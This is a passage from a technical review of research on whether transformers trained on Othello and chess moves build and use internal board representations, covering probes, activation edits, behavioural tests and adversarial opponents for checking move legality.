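Accurate probes leave open whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the recorded colour of one square:

1. Run the network on a prefix, and take the activation vector $x$ at the last position after the fourth layer.
2. Choose a target board $B'$ that differs from the present board in the colour of one disc.
3. Adjust $x$ in small steps until the probe reads $B'$. With $p_\theta$ for the two-layer probe, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ for a penalty that is large when the probe gives $B'$ a low probability, each step is

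$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

4. Pass the result through the next layer, adjust the output of that layer in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that are legal on $B'$.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustment with a single addition at each layer. If $v_d$ is the direction that the linear probe uses for the label $d$ on a given square, the edit is

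$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\,v_d.$$

Adding the "mine" direction turns an opponent's disc into one's own, and adding the "empty" direction removes a disc altogether.

Both teams scored their edits on sets of 1,000 positions. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | Errors per position | Errors without the edit |
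|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, reachable boards | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Gradient steps, unreachable boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Vector addition, changing an owner | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Vector addition, removing a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |

Each illegal move among the top $N$ adds two errors to this score, because it always displaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of positions had any error. However, the edits require fairly small changes in the output. Li and colleagues report that changing one disc altered the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average.

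No legal game can produce the unreachable boards, so they could not have appeared in the network's training data. Its correct predictions on them must come from applying something like the rules to the edited record, which is strong evidence that the record has a causal role. Testing these boards adds nothing to coverage, because a model checker that starts from the opening position never reaches them.

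Nanda points out that the gradient method is a powerful optimisation that can easily push a network far from its normal functioning, so the network might reach the right moves by an unusual route. Vector addition carries much less of this risk. Its directions come from a probe trained only to read the board, not to change the output, so there is no reason for them to pick out an unrelated pathway that happens to give the right moves.

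### Why one layer is not enough

Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit because the network undid it. In one example, they changed the colour of the disc on C4 after the fifth layer. The probe read the new colour at that point but read the old colour again after the sixth layer. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the network eventually stopped restoring the old colour.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg attribute this to the structure of a transformer. The edit changes only the vector at the last position, so the vectors for all earlier moves still carry information about the true game, and attention in the next layer brings it back in. They suggest that someone may yet find a way to edit all positions at a single layer, which would prevent this. Nanda and colleagues also suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream at the same position,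 or that the network may be able to repair its own computation after damage, as researchers have observed in language models. Nanda suggests that such redundancy may come from training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards it for storing the same information more than once.

Single-layer edits sometimes work anyway. In early trials, Nanda took the component of $x$ along the "mine" direction $v$ of a square and reversed it after one layer:

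$$x' = x - (1+c)(x\cdot v)\,v,$$

where $v$ has length one and $c = 1$ simply changes the sign. This made the right moves legal in the first case, but others needed a different $c$ or a different layer, and newly legal moves tended to receive lower scores than moves that had been legal all along.

Hazineh and colleagues studied single-layer edits more systematically. They took two possible moves from the same position, played one, and edited the network's record of the board to match the position after the other. They measured how closely the resulting output matched the network's unedited output after the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes were at or near their most accurate there. The network has apparently finished using the board by those layers, even though the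 probes can still read it.

Editing the board reliably in this network means writing the same record into five layers in turn. This matters for the choice of abstract state, because a formal model has one state at each step, and the notation $h(s)[r]$ for the activations after an edit suggests that the new record is written in a single place. The evidence that the network uses the board is therefore about a board that several layers read and rewrite, with each layer holding only a version of it.

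Hazineh and colleagues found that a network with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could decode much of the board from it, but editing this board representation did not steer its predictions. A network with four layers and one head, however, behaved much like the eight-layer one.

How well edits work also depends on the rules of the game. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks of the same design on ordinary Othello and on three simpler games, then used probes to edit each network. In one of the simpler games, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. Enclosed discs still turn over, but only 0.27 per move on average, against 2.2 in ordinary Othello. The best prediction still depends on the whole board, and probes decoded the board well, but edits worked much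 less well. The other two games have no flipping, and every simplification made the board harder to edit. Brodjian and colleagues relate this to how strongly the prediction task pushes a network to compress its history into a board. When flips are rare, a disc nearly always belongs to whoever placed it, so a network may gain little from computing the board first. The clean results for ordinary Othello may therefore be partly due to its unusually frequent flips.

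### Seven other language models

Li and colleagues' result doesn't depend on one architecture, at least for legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the same kind of data. After training on the full set of random games, every model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time. After only 2 million games, the error rates were still between about 7% and 17%.

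When Yuan and Søgaard had the fully trained models generate two moves in a row, the error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. The models get a single move wrong less than 0.1% of the time, so two predictions should produce an error less than 0.2% of the time. Either the generated moves lead to harder positions than those in random games, or generating two moves in a row is a different task from predicting one.

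For evidence about internal representations, they fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's and measured how similar the two then were. On random games the similarity ranged from 73% to 97%, which they regard as stronger support for an internal board than the earlier probes. This claim seems too strong, because the models compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time. Two models could also resemble each other because both record the list of moves. The similarity suggests that different architectures arrive at similar representations, but without probes for individual squares or edits to the vectors, it doesn't establish that they share a representation of the board.

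### From squares to whole boards

A model checker needs the whole board, and per-square accuracy flatters the record. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy would read all 64 squares correctly on

$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$$

of boards. For the two-layer colour probe, with 98.3% accuracy, the figure would be only 0.33.

Errors tend to occur together. Nanda and colleagues found that they are more common towards the end of the game. Discs also flip in lines, so an error about one line can make several neighbouring squares wrong at once. Errors about which squares are empty are rare. A probe could already tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step.

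At 99.6% accuracy, an average of $64 \times 0.004 \approx 0.26$ squares per board are misread. Since a faulty board has at least one misread square, at most 26% of boards can be faulty and at least 74% must be entirely right, however the errors are distributed. If the errors were as concentrated as possible, with every square wrong on a few boards, 99.6% of boards would be right. Clustering therefore probably raises the true share above 77%, but there are still about 15 misread squares on average over the 59 positions of a full game. Wherever one occurs, the decoded board may no longer follow from the previous one by the rules. Some of these errors may come from the probe and not the network, but a proof that relies on this decoder is affected either way.

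The network's outputs have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from the network's probabilities, and only 885 were legal throughout. That is roughly one illegal move in 475, or 0.2%, much higher than the 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported. Their figure covers only the most probable move in each position, whereas sampling sometimes picks a less probable one. Both rates are above zero, and which one matters for legal-move soundness depends on how the network's moves are chosen.

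An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of position. In Garg's test of the same network, the most probable move was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions, or 0.06%. Directly after a pass, it was illegal in 1.33% of positions, more than twenty times the overall rate. Because there were only 34 errors in total, positions after a pass can have made up at most about 4% of the test, so they had little effect on the average. Someone looking for an illegal move could steer the game towards passes and reach these positions far more often than in random play.

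## Othello: what the board does not explain

The probes and edits show that the network trained on random games builds a representation of the board and that its predictions depend on it, but they don't rule out that the predictions also depend on other things. If the network predicts some moves without using the board, a formal model whose only state is the board will not capture how it does so.

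### Legal moves that come before the board

Nanda and colleagues looked for such a route by comparing the layers at which the board and the legal moves first appear. They applied linear probes at each layer and noted the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the network's final output step directly to each layer's vector and noted the first layer at which the top $N$ moves were exactly the $N$ legal ones. If the network computes the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves.

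Early in the game, the full board usually appears in an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves start to appear first, and by the endgame this happens often. Probe accuracy also falls late in the game, and in a growing share of positions the probes don't recover a completely correct board from any layer.

Getting all 64 squares right is a strict standard, so Nanda and colleagues tried two looser ones. One required only 90% of the squares to be right, and the other required only the squares that make each legal move playable. By these standards, the model still computed the legal moves before the board in many positions late in the game.

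The board still influences the network after move 30. In 1,000 edited positions from that part of the game, the network made 0.112 errors per position, compared with 1.988 without the edits. The edits work about as well there as they do across the whole game.

Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may contain several circuits (groups of components that together carry out one computation) for finding legal moves. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simple circuit might combine "empty" with a feature such as "surrounded by one player's discs" and usually be right. Alternatively, the early layers may make a rough prediction by simple means, and later layers may correct it using the board. The predictions do improve gradually, with the most probable move being illegal 21.5% of the time after the first layer, 4.9% after the fifth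 and 0.1% after the last. Both explanations are consistent with the edits working, and both could be true.

They do not settle why the board representation becomes less accurate late in the game. The network may not need a perfect board because it has other circuits, or it may rely on those circuits because it fails to compute a perfect board. Part of the drop could also come from Nanda and colleagues' labels, which are wrong after a pass, since passes are more common late in the game.

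Predicting the rest of the game from a late position also requires less than the full board. With one empty square left, only who can legally play there matters, so an enormous number of different boards are equivalent. Brodjian and colleagues make the general point that the *causal state*, the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does, can be coarser than the board. A late record of the board could therefore contain errors and still be a sufficient state, provided the errors fall on discs that can no longer affect the game. Nanda and colleagues' test with only the necessary squares doesn't settle this, because it covers only the next move.

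### A board built from local rules

In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons in this network proposed the "bag of heuristics" account, in which many local rules jointly produce the network's board. Each rule covers a few squares and is sometimes wrong. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work. One neuron in the second layer implements the rule that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the representation of B4, C4 and D4 should shift towards "yours", meaning that they belong to the player who just moved.

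The rule doesn't check who owned B4 and C4. Suppose B4 already belonged to the player who took A4, and C4 to the other player. Nothing in the row flips, but the rule still pushes C4 towards the wrong owner, so other rules have to outweigh it.

An ordinary Othello program stores one board and updates it after every move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this, because attention in each layer uses the previous layer's output at earlier positions. If the network completes each board in its fifth layer, the sixth is the first that can use the finished board from the previous move, and by then the current board is already complete. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take 60 layers, one for each move of the longest game.

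The transition condition requires the present board and the move to determine the next board. It holds wherever the decoded boards before and after a move are both correct. But the network doesn't compute the second board from the first, so the condition describes two separate computations that happen to agree. A verifier would normally prove this by induction, assuming that the board is right after $n$ moves and showing that one more move keeps it right. That assumption doesn't help here, because a correct board after $n$ moves doesn't guarantee a correct one after $n+1$. The proof would have to show that the local rules together produce the right board for every sequence of moves. Rules tied to particular squares would make the proof even longer, since a result about A4 may not apply to the same pattern elsewhere.

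Later circuit-level work supports part of the heuristics account. Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the true board, the last move and the discs that had just flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the activations of the well-described neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply, especially for the sixth and seventh layers.

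Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. For each square, they chose a pattern of three squares that makes a move there legal, and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to it. Outside the central 4 × 4 block, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern. In positions where a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 8%. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in about two thirds of positions with the chosen pattern, something else kept the move's probability at or above a tenth of its original value. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

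One candidate comes from Jim Maar's bachelor's thesis project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025). According to Singh and colleagues, Maar found circuits that carry changes in disc ownership forward to later moves and don't fit the local-rules description. Nanda and colleagues had already found a direction in the activations that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting this direction for one flipped disc made the network choose moves as if that disc hadn't flipped, with 0.486 errors per position compared with 1.686 without the edit. The network thus represents the difference between successive boards, even though it has too few layers to add up the differences one at a time.

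### How much passes through the board

The later layers might still depend only on the board, however the network builds it. Brodjian and colleagues tested this more directly than earlier edits had. They trained a small network to turn a board into an activation vector, then used its output to replace the whole vector at the last position of their own Othello network. The new vector contained no information about the game except the target board.

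A single replacement of this kind was enough to change the predictions after the fourth or fifth layer, but it failed from the sixth layer onwards. Brodjian and colleagues infer that the network gathers information from earlier moves, compresses it into a board around the middle layers, and then computes legal moves without using the earlier moves again. This is good evidence that the board is nearly sufficient for predicting the next move. However, even at the best setting, the edit removed only 62% of the error over the whole output, so the match was far from exact. Brodjian and colleagues also made every edit after 20 moves, well before the point in the game at which Nanda and colleagues found that legal moves appear in the network before the board does.

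Singh and colleagues looked for a second copy of the board that such edits might miss. After the sixth layer, they removed the directions that a linear probe used for each square and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they take as confirmation that the board representation is unique. But 33% is strangely low, because always guessing "empty" is right on about half of all squares. Unless the score weighted the three labels equally, the new probe did worse than that constant guess. The experiment also can't exclude a copy encoded nonlinearly.

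### Two openings that reach the same board

A behavioural test avoids these difficulties because it needs no probe. Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
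| Tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test used 1,000 simulated random games and picked boards that at least two of the games had reached. The network generated 30 complete continuations from one game's prefix, and the test checked whether it also allowed every move of each continuation after the other game's prefix. A move counted as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 0.01. The pair of prefixes failed if any move in the 30 continuations was disallowed.

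A score of 0.98 on such a demanding test is strong evidence that the random-game network responds to the board and not to the order of moves that produced it. About 2% of pairs still failed, so the board isn't strictly a sufficient state for this network. The true failure rate may be higher, because 30 samples can miss a disagreement. Random games also diverge quickly, so almost all the boards that two games share come from the opening. The test therefore provides little evidence about long games that reach the same late board, and the probes are least accurate on late boards.

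The tournament-trained network failed on almost every pair, but these scores probably understate how well it learned the rules. It learned to predict strong players' moves, so it may give a legal but poor move a probability below 0.01, and the test would count that move as illegal. The order of moves may also carry information about the players, so even an ideal predictor of tournament play could give different probabilities after two openings that lead to the same board.

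Vafa and colleagues' detour test is fairer in this respect, because the network only has to choose one legal move at a time. While the network generated a game, they replaced some of its moves with other randomly chosen legal moves and counted the games in which it never made an illegal move.

| Chance of replacing each move | Random-game network | Tournament-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
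| 1% | 99% | 66% |
| 10% | 97% | 5% |
| 25% | 97% | 1% |
| 50% | 99% | 1% |

The tournament-trained network breaks down even faster than the second row suggests. At a 1% chance per move, about 55% of 60-move games contain no replacement at all. If all of those stayed legal, only about a quarter of the games with a replacement did. One or two unexpected moves are usually enough to make this network play illegally. The random-game network produced at least 96% legal games even when each replacement was the legal move it had ranked lowest. (Cao and colleagues found a lower rate because they sampled each move.)

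### Why tournament games teach less of the rules

In the random games, every legal move is equally likely, so the best possible prediction is an even distribution over the legal moves. Training penalises the network for leaving out any legal move or including an illegal one. If the legal moves on two boards differ by even one square, the best predictions also differ, so training pushes the network to tell the boards apart.

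Strong players avoid most legal moves. A network trained on their games gains little from learning whether a bad move is legal, since it should give that move a low probability either way. It also gains little from distinguishing two boards on which experts would play the same move. Because experts return to familiar openings and patterns, the network can predict many moves by recognising the sequence. Replacing a move with a random one takes the game out of those familiar sequences, so the network has to rely on rules that its training gave it little reason to learn.

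The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the amount of data differed too. Li and colleagues had roughly 140,000 tournament games and 20 million random ones. Some of the tournament-trained network's weakness may therefore come from training on too few games. Training on 140,000 random games would help separate the two causes.

Both networks produced legal games every time without detours, and failed only when detours led to unusual play. For verification, this matters more than the cause of the failures, because a property that holds on games like those in the training data may fail when an opponent plays an unusual but legal move. A proof of legal-move soundness has to cover every such move.

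### Boards grouped by their legal moves

Training on random games has a limit of its own, since it rewards correct next moves and not correct boards. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, investigated which boards a trained network tends to treat alike when it learns something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared the networks' answers on other prefixes. With $\hat m_D(s)$ for the answer after training on the set $D$, the two scores are

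$$\text{respect} = P\big(\hat m_D(s)=\hat m_D(s') \mid \text{same board}\big),$$

$$\text{distinguish} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(s)=\hat m_D(s') \mid \text{different boards}\big),$$

rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. All the prefixes came from 210 reorderings of the same ten opening moves. Otherwise, a network could have scored well just by recognising which sets of moves were the same.

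A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had made the transformer more likely to give different boards the same answer.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues compared pairs of different boards that have the same legal moves with pairs that don't. In all five architectures they tried, the networks' answers were significantly more alike for pairs with the same legal moves. They also trained networks to output the board itself. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board.

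The transformer must still have learned more about the board than which moves are legal. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained it to report which colour has more discs, its accuracy was 96% with earlier Othello training and 75% without, and the legal moves alone don't reveal which colour is ahead. The test with random labels measures which distinctions a network carries over most readily to a new task, and the network may hold others that it carries over less readily.

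A transformer can look back at the earlier moves at every step, so it hardly needs a full state in its latest vector. That can't fully explain the grouping, because the other four architectures show it too, and they are recurrent or similar networks that must carry everything forward from step to step.

If a verifier used these groups as abstract states, the model would be too coarse. For example, two boards might differ only in part of the top row, with the rest of that row and the second row empty on both.

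| | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First board | empty | yours | mine | mine | mine | empty |
| Second board | empty | yours | mine | yours | mine | empty |

On both boards, the only legal move in this row is A1, which encloses the disc on B1, so the boards have the same legal moves and belong to the same group. After A1, the opponent can play F1 on the second board, because the discs on D1 and F1 would enclose the one on E1. On the first board F1 is illegal, because the opponent has no disc left in the row. The same move therefore takes two boards from one group to different groups.

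The set of legal moves therefore determines which moves can come next but not which can follow them, so it has no transition function. A model checker could allow both successors, but it would then raise false alarms about F1 on the first board.

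## Chess: a readable board and illegal moves

In Othello, the discs on the board and the player to move determine everything that can follow. In chess, two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces with the same player to move and still differ in what can happen later. A network could therefore track all 64 squares perfectly and still lack a state sufficient to determine what can follow. Chess is also a better test of what a network learns from human play, because websites have published billions of human games, while the tournament-trained Othello network was trained on only about 140,000.

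### What a chess state contains

Six kinds of piece in two colours give each square 13 possible contents, including empty. Besides the squares, the rules of chess depend on:

- the side to move;
- castling rights (castling moves the king and a rook together, and a player may do it only if neither has moved earlier in the game, so each player starts with two such rights);
- en passant (if a pawn has just advanced two squares, an enemy pawn may capture it as if it had advanced only one, but only on the very next move);
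- the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a long run without either is a draw;
- the earlier positions, because a position that recurs often enough is also a draw.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, encode all of this except the earlier positions as 75 labels: 64 for the squares, one for the side to move, four for castling, two for en passant, and four for two counters, one of which numbers the moves of the game.

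A short example shows why the squares alone are not enough. In the notation that most of these studies use, a move names its starting square and its ending square, and here a move always means one player's turn. Take the prefixes

$$s = \text{g1f3 g8f6}, \qquad s' = \text{g1f3 g8f6 h1g1 f6g8 g1h1 g8f6}.$$

Both prefixes lead to the same arrangement of pieces with White to move. In $s'$, White's rook has left its corner and come back, so White can no longer castle on that side. The legal next moves are still the same after both prefixes, because a bishop stands between the king and the rook. The shortest continuation that is legal after $s$ but not after $s'$ has five moves, in which White advances a pawn, brings the bishop out and castles, with two replies by Black in between. A decoder that reads only the squares produces the same record for both prefixes, although a network that had learned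 the rules would allow different continuations after them.

The draw rules are less important for legality because they never forbid a particular move. They only determine when the game is over, which matters if the network also has to predict that.

Two studies have decoded the board from chess networks trained on move sequences: *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026). Both probe only the 64 squares, so even perfect results would not recover castling rights or en passant availability. Karvonen trains separate probes for White's and Black's moves, so the probes don't have to decode whose turn it is.

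### Locating pieces without a probe

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested a network's record of the board without using a probe. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 human games, with one token for each starting square and one for each ending square. If a prefix stops after the starting square f1, the network's next token is the square where it would move the piece on f1. If that piece is a bishop and the network predicts g1, it probably represents the piece incorrectly, since bishops move only diagonally.

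They also trained versions in which a letter for the piece type appeared before some moves. When given a game followed by "N", for knight, such a network produces the square of a knight. On 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game, the network gave a correct square 100.0% of the time for the type of piece that actually moved next, and 99.6% for another type that could have moved.

Legal destinations were harder. Without the extra letters, the network chose a legal one for 97.7% of the pieces that actually moved and for 91.9% of other movable pieces. The errors changed with the amount of training data:

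| Kind of error, per 1,000 positions | 15,000 training games | 200,000 training games |
|---|---|---|
| That kind of piece can't move that way | 168 | 1 |
| Another piece blocks the path | 48 | 10 |
| The move leaves the player's own king in check | 40 | 12 |

The larger training set almost eliminated errors about what stands on the starting square. The remaining errors were on moves whose legality depends on the positions of several pieces. The network could therefore record each square accurately and still apply the rules incorrectly. This possibility matters for the later dispute about whether chess networks use their boards.

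Toshniwal and colleagues also trained networks that could attend only to the 50 most recent tokens in each layer. With 50,000 training games, the share of legal destinations was 86.0% for these networks and 92.9% for the unrestricted ones. A complete chess state would make the earlier moves unnecessary, so this drop suggests that the unrestricted networks went back to the list of moves rather than just carrying such a state forward.

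### Deleting a piece from the record

Karvonen trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read games one character at a time, in ordinary chess notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The 8-layer network played legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer network 99.8%. Memorised games can't explain this, because every game in a sample of 100 had diverged from the training data within 20 moves.

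Linear probes using the "mine" and "yours" labels from Othello classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. Accuracy was highest at the sixth of eight layers in the smaller network and the twelfth of sixteen in the larger one. The decoded board therefore had on average about 0.6 wrong squares in the smaller network and about 0.26 in the larger one.

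To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen identified the piece it was about to move in each of 5,000 positions. He then subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the residual stream at several layers and sampled five moves. He left the list of moves given to the network unchanged. If the edit worked, the network would move as if the piece were gone.

| Network | Legal without the piece | Legal on the true board |
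|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, unedited | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers, unedited | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The rise from 41% to about 90% overstates the evidence. Most of the unedited network's moves that were counted as illegal were moves of the deleted piece, so an edit that only made the network less likely to move that piece would raise the score a lot without changing the board on which it based its other moves. The last column gives better evidence. After the edit, at least $92.0 - 85.4 = 6.6\%$ of the 16-layer network's moves were legal only with the piece gone, for instance because another piece moved onto the vacated square. Before the edit, at most 0.1% were. The edit therefore led the network to make new moves as well as suppressing old ones, as one would expect if it used a board to choose its moves.

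The edits were less reliable than those in Othello, and they blurred the decoded positions of other pawns. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each position until the moves were legal, the success rate rose to about 98%. This search makes the test easier to pass, so the 92% is a better measure of how reliable the edits are. He tested only deletions, so it remains unknown whether an edit could add a piece or turn a knight into a bishop.

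The effect of an edit depended heavily on where he made it. In the 8-layer network, edits to a single layer gave these rates of legal moves without the piece, against 41.0% for no edit at all:

| Edited layer | Legal moves (%) | Change from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
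| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

Editing the fifth layer alone worked nearly as well as editing several layers, while editing the last layer did almost nothing. Edits to the first two layers made the network perform worse than no edit, presumably because they damaged its computation of the board.

The networks also represented the players' skill, which is not part of a chess position. A linear probe on the larger network could distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% in an untrained network. Adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the network's score against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The network can therefore choose different moves in the same chess position, depending on the quality of the earlier play. A formal model of which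 move the network chooses would have to include the skill estimate or allow every move the network might choose at any level of skill.

### Networks trained to report the whole state

Training a network only to predict moves may do little to make it track every part of the position. Walker and Lyons avoided this problem by training networks to output the state itself. After every move in 10 million Lichess games, the network had to give all 75 labels, and the answer counted as correct only if every label was right.

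Three recurrent architectures, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, learned the task with fewer parameters than a transformer. They carry a hidden state of fixed size from move to move. With about 8 million parameters, the transformer got 74.4% of states in human games exactly right, while the recurrent networks got between 96.6% and 99.1%. With about 40 million parameters, accuracy on human games no longer distinguished the architectures.

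Walker and Lyons then tested the networks on games of random legal moves. These games averaged about 328 moves, compared with 69 for the human games, so they ran a second test with the random games cut to the lengths of the human games. The table gives the percentage of states that the largest networks reported exactly.

| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length | Full length, ignoring counters |
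|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 | 81.10 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 | 84.64 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 | 92.01 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 | 87.43 |

The last column is the relevant one for legality in long games, because the counters never forbid a move. Gated DeltaNet looks worst on full-length random games mainly because it gets both counters right only 65.9% of the time. It still gets the side to move, castling and en passant right 99.9% of the time.

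The results in the middle columns are a bigger problem for a proof. On random games of human length, the transformer's error rate was about 65 times higher than on human games, and it tracked only 76.6% of the random games correctly from start to finish. Its accuracy on human games stayed at 99.95% when Walker and Lyons excluded every position that occurred in the training data, so familiar positions don't explain its success there. The network had also seen every individual move in the random games before. It had learned ways of updating the state that work for the kinds of position people reach but fail more often in other positions.

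The transformer's accuracy on whole states fell sharply as games went on. In random games, it reported 99.99% of states exactly in the first 20 moves, 72.8% around move 250 and 0.04% around move 410. Around move 410, it still got 96% of the individual labels right. The gap between accuracy on squares and on whole boards appears again here, even though the network was trained directly to report the state.

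### Five opponents that play only legal moves

Because no one can list every chess position, Balogh and Jelasity looked for illegal moves by making networks play against opponents designed to provoke them. Write $W(s)$ for the legal continuations of $s$ and $m(s)$ for the network's choice. In their definition, a network is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

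In the main tests, $m(s)$ is built from the network's most probable tokens. The definition concerns only the move the network chooses, so it needs no probability threshold like the one Vafa and colleagues used. One illegal move after a legal prefix refutes it.

They trained 24 transformers with 12 layers and 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training methods. Three datasets contained random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three were 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The first training method was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal tokens. The other two were the same as the first two, but with a linear board probe trained jointly with the network.

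Each network played Black from 1,000 openings of ten moves, which came from its own training data. The opponents played White and made only legal moves, but chose among them differently:

- The random opponent picked any legal move.
- The cooperative opponent picked the legal move that the network itself considered most probable.
- The detour opponent, which follows Vafa and colleagues, picked the legal move that the network considered least probable.
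- The board attack picked the move after which the board probe was most wrong.
- The illegal-move attack tried each legal move and picked the one after which some illegal reply was most probable.

With $M(b \mid s)$ for the probability that the network gives to the move $b$, the illegal-move attack plays

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \ \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa).$$

None of the networks was sound. The networks trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but each failed in some of the attacked games. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a failure for two networks trained by ordinary next-token prediction.

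| Opponent | 10 million random games | Lichess | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67 | 11 | 50 |
| Cooperative | 17 | 29 | 35 |
| Detour | 52 | 7 | 37 |
| Board attack | 54 | 6 | 25 |
| Illegal-move attack | 97 | about 39 | 86 |

The Lichess network made legal moves 99.85% of the time on test games. If its errors were independent, about 6% of games in which it made 40 moves would contain an illegal move. The illegal-move attack succeeded in about 39% of games. When Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with 60 random legal moves, 30 by each side, the attack's success rate rose to 86.4%.

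From familiar openings, this network had withstood four of the five opponents better than the network trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to its tendency to steer towards familiar positions, since it gives most of its probability to a few good moves. The random openings removed that advantage. The Othello network trained on tournament games had the same weakness, and its training set was far smaller. Because the chess network was also weak despite having more data, the small training set can't have been the only cause of the Othello network's weakness.

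Test results also depend on the choice of opponent. On familiar openings, the detour opponent made the Lichess network fail in about 7% of games, and a tester with no stronger method might have concluded that the network was nearly sound.

These failures include predictions that the game is over when it isn't, which Balogh and Jelasity count along with illegal moves. Such false endings made up slightly more than half of the illegal-move attack's successes against the network trained on 10 million random games, and most of the cooperative opponent's successes against the Lichess network. They are easier to excuse in the Lichess network, because about 70% of its training games stopped before the rules required it, usually because a player resigned, so predicting an early end matched the data. The remaining illegal moves are still more than enough to refute soundness.

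Game length explains some of the other failures. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that point, especially those trained to spread their probability over all legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract board that works at any length. A simpler possible explanation is that the GPT-2 design they used learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for places beyond the longest game. A proof could reasonably be limited to games of up to 150 moves, but soundness fails within that limit too. Against the illegal-move attack, the next-token network trained on 10 million random games lasted only 51.5 moves on average after the opening. A second set of 24 networks, built on the LLaMA design, was even less sound and made most of its errors before move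 150.

### The case against the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board plays no causal role in predicting the next move. Three results support this.

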